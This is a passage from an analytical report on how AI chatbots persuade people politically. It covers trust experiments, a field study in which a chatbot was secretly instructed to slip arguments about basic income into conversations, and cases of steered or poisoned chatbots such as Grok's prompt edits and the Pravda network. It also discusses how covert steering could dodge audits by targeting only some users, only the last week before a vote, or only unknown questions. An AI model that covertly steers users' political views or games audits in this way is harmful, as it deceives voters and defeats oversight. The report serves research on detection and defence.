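An assistant can influence people with even less of an argument. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a writing assistant with biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes towards the position those suggestions favored. Someone who accepts such a suggestion puts the opinion in their own text and may never think of it as a claim from a source they could trust or distrust.

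### How much of the influence comes from trust

When an AI argues for a position, it seems to keep most of its influence even if people doubt the source. Warnings about motives reduced that influence by a quarter to a half, and labels had small or inconsistent effects. This fits the evidence that persuasion depends largely on how many claims an AI makes.

But the effects of these warnings probably understate how much trust matters, because the warnings did not eliminate it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning lowered general trust in AI by only 0.10 standard deviations. A person certain that ChatGPT was lying might not have been persuaded at all.

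Labelling experiments are even weaker evidence on whether persuasion needs trust. A woman who reads that a similar bus tax reduced traffic in another city can't check the claim on the spot, so it influences her only if she assumes that nobody made it up. People usually make that assumption about strangers as well as machines. The experiments compared two sources that participants were willing to believe, and Gallegos and colleagues described both as experts. Their result is good evidence that AI does not have much more authority than a human expert, but it does not show that the same words would persuade people if they came from a source nobody believed.

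Trust should matter more when the AI gives a bare answer, because the reader has no argument to judge. The results on search summaries are consistent with this, but a better test would lower trust in a randomly chosen group of people before showing them a summary.

Persuasion can also increase trust. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory raised people's trust in AI more than one arguing against it. So when a survey finds more trust among people who agree with their chatbot, the chatbot's arguments may have increased that trust.

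### If AI becomes a partisan issue

American politicians have begun to treat chatbots as allies or opponents. Trump has signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and prominent Democrats have accused AI systems of racial and gender bias. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but most people did not yet have strong opinions about its politics.

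If such opinions spread, a chatbot's owner would find it harder to persuade the whole country of anything. If half of a chatbot's users came to believe that it favoured the other party, and this made it 28% less persuasive to them, its average influence would fall by 14%. The loss could be greater in a real political fight than after one screen of text. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an experiment on American health policy in which information shifted people's views by 6 percentage points under neutral conditions, but by only 3 when the researchers had strengthened participants' party loyalties and made the message uncivil.

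People might also switch to a chatbot they thought was on their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test how people respond when they believe an AI favours their own party, but that belief could well make them less careful. The owner of a partisan chatbot would reach few opponents to convert, but could still urge sympathetic users to act. AI's effect on petition signing was mostly among people who were already sympathetic.

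Distrust would also make truthful chatbots less persuasive. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting participants' mistaken beliefs, so the warnings helped people keep those beliefs. A politician could use the same method against a chatbot that keeps contradicting their claims, without having to lie about the company.

A political campaign that uses its own chatbot also risks putting voters off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of campaign contact on issues they cared about. People found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They objected in similar ways to open attempts to persuade,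 whether by a chatbot or a human. A campaign that has to disclose its chatbot would risk this reaction with every voter it approached, whereas a company that secretly changed the instructions of a popular assistant would risk it only if somebody found out.

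## Persuasion in everyday use of chatbots

In the experiments on political argument, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. A company that secretly steered a popular assistant would be limited to the topics its users brought up. In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues built and steered their own chatbot under this constraint.

### Eight weeks with a steered chatbot

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. The chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, much like ChatGPT. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences and past conversations.

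For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to try the chatbot on tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would be used to it before the main experiment. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Chance then divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,422 used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income
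- 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot
- 632 used the ordinary chatbot and, after eight weeks, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income

The chatbot had secret instructions to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to work in one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only if the subject fit. For example, a man who asked how to budget after losing his job might have got a savings plan, followed by a remark that regular payments to everyone would make losing a job easier to bear. Participants in all three groups each earned $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

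At the end, 2,566 people answered questions about basic income. The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion and shows 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in views (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
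| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation therefore moved views about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the stealth effect was growing.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see the chatbot mention basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. Without the additions, reaching as many people would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

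Most political subjects would have been even harder to bring up. Immigration made up only 0.3% of conversations and abortion 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work and another 1.8% for economic problems.

### Why the effect was so much smaller

Limited exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Some mentions didn't take the assigned side, so assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who encountered an actual argument by only 51 percentage points. Allowing for that, the effect per person reached was about 0.07 standard deviations.

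The open conversation's effect of 0.36 is about five times the effect per person reached. Exposure thus accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker message for a factor of about five. These factors are rough because the interval for the effect per person reached runs from zero to 0.14. At the upper end, the weaker message would account for a factor of less than three.

The stealth chatbot's effect was likely weaker partly because its mentions were short. When it brought up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the people it reached saw its side in two or three conversations on average, so they may have read about 150 words in total. Length alone probably can't explain a fivefold difference, unless scattered remarks work much less well than a sustained argument.

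The effect's fading over time may explain part of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, whereas many stealth mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of that survey, the effect per person reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the figure for the whole group. If that estimate is right, fading accounts for a factor of about two in the fivefold difference, and everything else accounts for a factor of about two and a half. However, people who talked about money the day before the survey may differ from those who didn't, and the researchers looked at this group only after seeing the main results.

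Repeating the message more often did not make it more persuasive. Before the main experiment, some people's conversations had offered many natural openings to bring up basic income, while others' had offered very few. The third of the stealth group with the most openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This counts against the idea that a company could make up for brief messages by repeating them, at least when the number of persuasive conversations is this low.

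An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. In July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to stress the benefits of social media for mental health or to give a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media afterwards than those who got the balanced one. The difference was still 0.10 three weeks later, but by about nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

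The slant was as well hidden as the later arguments about basic income, but the whole conversation was about the subject. Similarly, a company that slanted its answers to questions users already ask would not need to introduce a topic into an unrelated conversation.

### What users noticed

Participants who had trusted the platform before the main experiment moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who hadn't. Theories of trust would predict a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). A convincing test of effects this small would need many more people.

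Although the mentions were brief, the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13) than the ordinary group did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. The secret instructions changed people's willingness to keep using the chatbot about three times as much as they changed opinions about basic income.

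The stealth group's trust in the chatbot did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But message counts are weak evidence that users would have kept using it, because the researchers paid them for ten conversations a week. Outside the study, someone who found the chatbot slightly annoying could have switched to a rival for free.

Stronger persuasion would be easier to notice. People rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be an attempt to persuade them than a neutral chat. Velez and colleagues also took messages that the stealth chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and generated new replies using the open-persuasion instructions. They scored both replies with a model trained to predict which answers users prefer. When both replies mentioned basic income, the stealth reply scored higher in 80% of pairs. A company whose chatbot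 argued harder would probably lose more users but persuade more of those who stayed.

### Reasons the effect could be larger or smaller

Several features of the experiment made stealth persuasion easier than it would normally be. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed opinions and that has attracted politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. They paid participants to keep talking, and then changed the home page to steer them towards economics.

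Other features of the study probably reduced the effect. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade, which can make a model considerably more persuasive. They also didn't test biased sources, which could affect every answer that draws on them. Participants had been using the chatbot for only about four weeks, and the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive information. That warning may also have reduced the effect, since a short warning about persuasion cut an AI's influence by a quarter to a half in the experiments on trust, though participants had months to forget this one.

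The sample was also more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. About 83% of participants had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states. If engaged people are harder to persuade, the effect on the whole electorate might be somewhat larger.

At least one test outside the laboratory has found strong persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests of GPT-4o on material from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Contractors who rated its arguments for OpenAI placed it at about the 78th percentile of the forum's human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted its arguments on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The accounts they used had false identities, including that of a rape victim.

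Linch concludes that laboratory studies may understate what AI can do without ethical constraints. However, the two percentiles measure different things, since one is based on ratings and the other on changes of mind. People on that forum have also asked for arguments against their views, so the Zurich accounts never had to raise a subject with someone who wanted help with a household budget.

### Long use and personalisation

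Most people who use a commercial assistant will eventually have done so for much longer than four weeks, and many assistants remember past conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, tested whether such memory increases an assistant's influence. For five days, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the AI started afresh every day. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

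In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days went by, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation did not make them feel closer to it, and after the first session both personalised groups were less willing than the other participants to follow its advice. The researchers suggest that an AI can feel intrusive when it seems to know personal details about someone it has just met.

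On the last day, participants considered the AI's ideas for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the group whose AI had no memory. People whose AI remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

So regular use seems to make people more receptive, while personal data adds little. The political experiments also found that personal information barely increases persuasion. But this experiment lasted only five days, everyone talked to the AI daily, and nobody tried to change participants' politics, so it can't show whether years of good advice would make a user more open to an argument about taxes.

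After the five days, people whose AI had no memory, or remembered only their conversations, felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before. If long use has this effect more widely, it could help a manipulator, because people may get fewer second opinions that could expose a biased answer.

### How often people bring up politics

Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot has its best chance to persuade when users raise politics themselves, but that users seldom do. Their evidence includes Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September. In about 0.01% of them, or roughly 25, users asked whom or what to vote for.

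Records from other parts of the year come from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) and from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, in which the newsletter Free Systems analyzes data that Anthropic released.

| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% | Free Systems |
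| 21–27 September | Touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | Anthropic |
| 21–27 September | About elections or voting | 0.51% | Anthropic |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% | Anthropic |
| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% | Anthropic |

Conversations about elections were about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September. Primaries had a smaller effect. In eight states that voted in May, the share of conversations about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries.

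Political conversations with chatbots are rare over a full year, but they cluster in the days just before an election, when a change of mind has the least time to fade before the vote. This timing weakens the argument that they are too rare to matter. A company that wanted to swing an election could wait until the last week to alter its chatbot, which would also leave less time for anyone to catch it.

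A topic that comes up in a small share of conversations can also reach a large share of users. The stealth chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations but reached 60% of its users. On the same platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, or almost one conversation for every two participants over the eight weeks. Some people will have had several of these conversations and many none, and the study's participants followed politics more closely than most people.

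According to Free Systems, only 3% of political conversations with Claude in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation, while nearly half produced an explanation. This is only partly reassuring, because an explanation could also influence a vote. For example, if someone asks what a bus tax would do, an explanation that leaves out the tax's cost could decide how they vote.

Anthropic found that people mostly asked Claude for information about well-known races, such as where a candidate stood. In contests they knew little about, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they far more often asked for help weighing the options or choosing. The observation that politically engaged people are hard to persuade offers little reassurance in these contests, because even people who follow politics closely may have no opinion about a county judge.

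The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter named Taylor who consulted Claude before the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, but was undecided between the incumbent, Karen Bass, and the council member Nithya Raman. Claude gave her links to voter guides and advised her to vote for Bass. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not.

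Claude's advice addressed the aim Taylor had given it, and nothing suggests a hidden motive. But a chatbot secretly instructed to favour Bass could have given the same advice for the same stated reason, and Taylor could not have told the difference.

All these records come from one company's chatbot, which Americans use largely for business tasks and homework. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini may ask about politics at a different rate.

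### An example with a million voters

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 voters, all of whom vote on a basic income proposal, and half of them use the same chatbot. If the company added stealth arguments that shifted the vote among these 500,000 users by 1 percentage point, as in the field experiment, 5,000 people would change their votes. If the chatbot instead argued openly with 1% of its users, or 5,000 people, and these conversations had the 21-point effect, 1,050 of them would change their votes.

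| Method | People included | Effect on the vote | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth arguments, all users | 500,000 | 1 point | 5,000 |
| Open conversation, 1% of users | 5,000 | 21 points | 1,050 |
| Open conversation, 4.8% of users | 24,000 | 21 points | About 5,000 |
| Open conversation, 16% of users | 80,000 | 21 points | 16,800 |

The weak method can change more votes because it reaches a hundred times as many people. But the 1-point effect is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from a loss of 8,000 votes to a gain of 18,500. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment does not establish that stealth persuasion would change any votes. The evidence that it shifted views slightly is somewhat better.

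The share of users who would talk about the proposal is an assumption. Pew found that 8% of American adults used chatbots for information about the midterms. In this state, 8% of voters would be 80,000 people, or 16% of the chatbot's users. Changing 16,800 votes would take a long, persuasive conversation about this proposal with all 80,000, so 16,800 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

A company that wanted a particular result would also gain fewer votes from either method. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so the effects combine shifts in both directions. A company that wanted the proposal to pass could not gain votes from users who already supported it. If half of the users did, the gain would fall from 5,000 votes to about 2,500.

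Each converted voter moves a vote from one side to the other, so 5,000 conversions change the margin by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point of this electorate. That would reverse a defeat by 50.4% to 49.6%, but not one by 51% to 49%.

### The cost of reaching voters

A campaign without a popular chatbot has to pay for every conversation. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of gaining a vote by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them gains a vote. They tried three ways of getting people to talk to a political chatbot: an ordinary advertisement on Meta's platforms, one that offered $1, and a website that pays people to take surveys.

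| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than video only because of how the researchers adjusted the effects. In their survey experiment, videos and chatbots each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive in real life, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

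With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per vote, far less than with any of the chatbots. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably paying more attention than people waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller reduction. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey-takers did, so some reduction is surely needed.

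Newer models could lower the cost of persuading voters. In the later benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with an AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. If its lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the cost per vote would fall to between $32 and $49. However, better arguments would not make people more willing to start a conversation.

People's willingness to talk to the chatbot limits a campaign more than money does. The advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At the same rate, showing the advertisement to all 1,000,000 voters in the example would produce about 8,800 conversations and 440 votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to half of all American adults would gain 57,000 votes. They also calculate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million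 people and gain 21,000 votes, even with the effect cut to 1% of its original size.

### Detecting a steered chatbot

Stealth persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it there. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits that send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political.

An auditor who knew where to look could easily have caught the researchers' own chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the stealth chatbot argued against the user's view of basic income in about 121 conversations per 100 participants, compared with about one for the ordinary chatbot. When the researchers tested the final instructions on opening messages from real conversations, the chatbot brought up basic income in 23% to 30% of its replies. An auditor who sent 200 such messages would have seen about 50 mentions. Asking the chatbot about its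 instructions would have been less useful, because DeepSeek V3.2 did not reveal them in the researchers' tests.

An auditor who didn't know which subject to check would have to compare answers across many topics. A company that pushed its users generally to the left or right would have to change more of its chatbot's answers, which would give auditors more chances to notice.

Some kinds of steering would be harder to detect. The experimental chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so an auditor who only averaged its opinions might have thought it balanced. A company could also apply its instructions only to certain users, or only in the last week before a vote, and test accounts with no history might receive ordinary answers. An omitted fact is harder to notice than an added argument, since any short answer leaves out a great deal.

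Even a clear change in the answers would not show who caused it. A secret instruction, a new round of training or a batch of planted web pages could each make a chatbot more favourable to the same policy. To tell these causes apart, auditors would need access to the system prompt and training records, which only the company can provide.

Some outside checking is already possible. Anthropic has published its method and test data for measuring political bias so that others can repeat the evaluation. It is also working with three outside organisations, including a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics. But a dishonest company could make its chatbot behave well on any questions it knew in advance. Auditors would therefore also need unpublished questions, changed regularly and sent from accounts that look like ordinary users'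 accounts.

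## Cases of steered chatbots and accepted errors

Users and journalists have caught several steered chatbots without a formal audit, usually because the steering was clumsy. These cases prove that chatbots can be steered, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because steering that nobody notices never makes the news. Reporters also seldom measure what users believed afterwards.

### Grok and South Africa

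Early on 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. The change led Grok to repeatedly bring up "white genocide" for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics and received them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

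Users noticed at once. When one asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss it, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often give false accounts of their own workings, so this reply proved little by itself. But xAI soon confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

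One person with the right access could therefore change Grok's replies across X without retraining the model. The edit was poor propaganda because it also affected replies to unrelated questions, such as those about baseball. The stealth chatbot in the field experiment kept to related subjects and aroused only slight suspicion. If the xAI employee had altered only the answers to questions about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer. None of these reports measured whether anyone's view of South Africa changed.

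Users can also discover omissions. In February 2025, X users found that an update to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

### Later changes to Grok's political answers

That summer, Musk disliked Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation and said he would "fix that by morning" (WUSF, 2025). The first row of the table shows what happened to that answer. The other two rows come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

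| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | No answer without neutral statistics (May) | The left, in number of incidents (July) |
| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinite (8 July) | Two (11 July) |

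New York Times reporters tested how system prompts affected Grok's political answers by asking it the same 41 questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A business version that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

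xAI's prompts changed the political slant of Grok's answers, but not very precisely. After xAI told Grok to be "politically incorrect", Grok praised Adolf Hitler. The company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. The changes also affected answers about elections. In one reported by Fortune (2025), Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

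An owner's opinions can also influence a chatbot without an order from the owner. Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before it answered. xAI said this was wrong for a truth-seeking AI and rewrote the prompt to require "independent analysis", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025).

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found a less visible change between two later releases. It scored answers about abortion on a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position and 5 is neutral. Grok 3 rarely took a position at first, but when it did, it agreed with users on both sides, with average scores of 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily. It still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals, who got answers scoring between 3.9 and 4.7. An auditor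 who counted refusals as neutral and looked only at the overall average would have missed the change. Outsiders also can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

By October 2026, Grok heavily favoured Republicans when made to pick a candidate. The research studio Convovo, led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

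Neither figure proves that a company steered its model. A forced choice exaggerates small differences, because a model with a slight lean toward one party could name that party's candidate every time. The researchers found extra hidden instructions in some Grok queries, but much of Grok's lean seems to have depended on the web content it retrieved. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. When it could search the web, its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

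OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the interface for software developers, not ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps did refuse to pick a candidate, but Parikh got them to choose with simple workarounds, and their choices largely matched his earlier results. Few voters would go to that trouble. Parikh was more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, because a slant there would be less obvious.

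### The Pravda network

If a chatbot's politics depend partly on its search results, outsiders can try to change those results. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a warning by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than people.

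The network's output makes more sense if it is meant for chatbots. It published up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, according to Institute for Strategic Dialogue figures in Pulse-Z, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. A human audience that small could not justify so many articles, but a chatbot might pick them up in training or in a web search.

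In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 34% of their answers, gave no real answer in 18% and debunked the story in the rest. Academic researchers who audited four chatbots later that year found Russian disinformation in only about 5% of answers. They thought chatbots cited the network mainly when trustworthy outlets had written little on a subject, and that others were overstating the threat of deliberate manipulation.

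The two results are compatible because the rate depends on the questions asked. NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network was promoting, so its 34% is the rate for questions about those stories, not the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian propaganda. If, hypothetically, one question in 10,000 concerned such a story, about one answer in 30,000 would repeat it. Neither audit measured whether users believed the answers.

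A false story can also reach a chatbot through a respectable website. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda network pages cited as sources on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. A user who asked a chatbot for its source might then see a Wikipedia article, and would have to check that article's sources to find the Russian site.

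### Candidates who edit chatbots' answers

American candidates tried something similar in 2026, mostly with accurate information about themselves. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot first recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because she focused on small businesses. Lloyd, who also wanted to help small businesses, published a question-and-answer page on his website, and the chatbot then recommended him.

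Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, so one comparison doesn't prove that the new page caused the change. But the mechanism is plausible, since Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' answers about politics, found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer. Lloyd deceived nobody, but a voter who accepted the recommendation without checking it would have been choosing the candidate with the better web page, probably without knowing it.

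The consulting firm Visigent proposed doing this on a larger scale for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. In a presentation that Reuters obtained, the firm suggested hundreds of policy pages, posts on Reddit and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. Visigent would then keep changing the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. Reuters did not establish that his campaign adopted the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026).

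Ben Torres Ezrick, a former Google employee with no candidate to promote, may have been the most successful outsider at influencing chatbots' answers. He had AI agents compile profiles of thousands of candidates for his website, the Ballot Brief. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that when The Washington Post asked chatbots for a voter guide for an address in every American county, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. The site wrongly said that an Ohio senator had supported a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the mistake.

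Ballotpedia, an established election site with a staff of about 90, had been losing influence to such sites partly because its faulty security settings blocked ChatGPT. This supports the view that small or dubious sources do best where better ones are missing. Good sources on local races are often scarce, and voters often have no firm views on those races, so a planted claim could face little competition online and readers could accept it easily.

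The problem was also fairly easy to reduce once found. After the newspaper shared its results with OpenAI, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4% of answers. But finding the site had taken thousands of test questions, even though nobody had tried to hide it. Meanwhile, Claude, which had relied on established non-profit guides in the first round of tests, began linking to the Ballot Brief in the second.

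The number of voters who received such answers is uncertain. Pew's figure for the use of chatbots for election information is 8%, but the National Conference on Citizenship found higher figures. It found that about 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. It also found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, according to *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). That 40% may include people who only read an AI summary in a search engine, but this wouldn't explain the gap between 8% and 25%. If the 25% figure is right, about three times as many people could meet a planted claim as Pew's survey suggests. None of these reports measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

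### An invented football match and invented court cases

In October 2025, officials in Birmingham decided to exclude supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had warned of serious disorder and listed trouble at earlier matches, including one between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place.

It took about three months to find out where the match came from. Journalists began to question the police intelligence, and on 24 November the Home Office (2025) wrote to the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the coverage. Guildford repeatedly denied to parliament that the force had used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He blamed "one individual doing one Google search", as quoted in Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv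 debacle*. In January 2026, he apologised to MPs and told them the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

The false match may not have changed the decision. The police had other reasons for concern, including the deadly attack on a Manchester synagogue that month. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found in a preliminary assessment that the force's recommendation was influenced by confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already thinks (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). If the officers already favoured a ban, they had little reason to doubt a match that supported it.

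Courts have made similar mistakes. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce-court order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The appeals judges suspected the lawyer had used AI.

Nobody seems to have planned either falsehood, so these are cases of overreliance rather than manipulation. But they show how little persuasion a manipulator might need. Swinging even a close referendum takes thousands of votes, whereas the invented match passed through one police force to one committee, and the invented cases needed only one judge's signature. A person or an AI that wanted a particular decision could supply a false fact to an official looking for evidence. An official who relied on the same AI to check that fact would have the same problem as the politician whose AI filters his evidence.

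The manipulator would have to know which official would ask and what would suit them. The company that runs the chatbot is much better placed to know this than someone who plants web pages. Official decisions also leave records that journalists, inspectors and appeal courts can examine, as they did in both of these cases. A voter's conversation with a chatbot is usually not examined in this way.

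### The argument from missing effects

The cases so far show that people can steer chatbots and that institutions accept false answers, but not that AI has changed the views of a whole population. In "Where is all the AI persuasion?", Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, some sign of it should have appeared by now. He looks for such signs in the 2026 midterms and in foreign influence operations.

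Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence. If an advertisement changed minds in September, the October polls would already include its effect. Polls are also wrong for many other reasons, and a four-point error in the Democrats' favour could easily hide a half-point gain for Republicans. An AI-generated video is also still an ordinary advertisement, which can't answer a viewer's objections one by one as the AI did in the experiments that found large effects.

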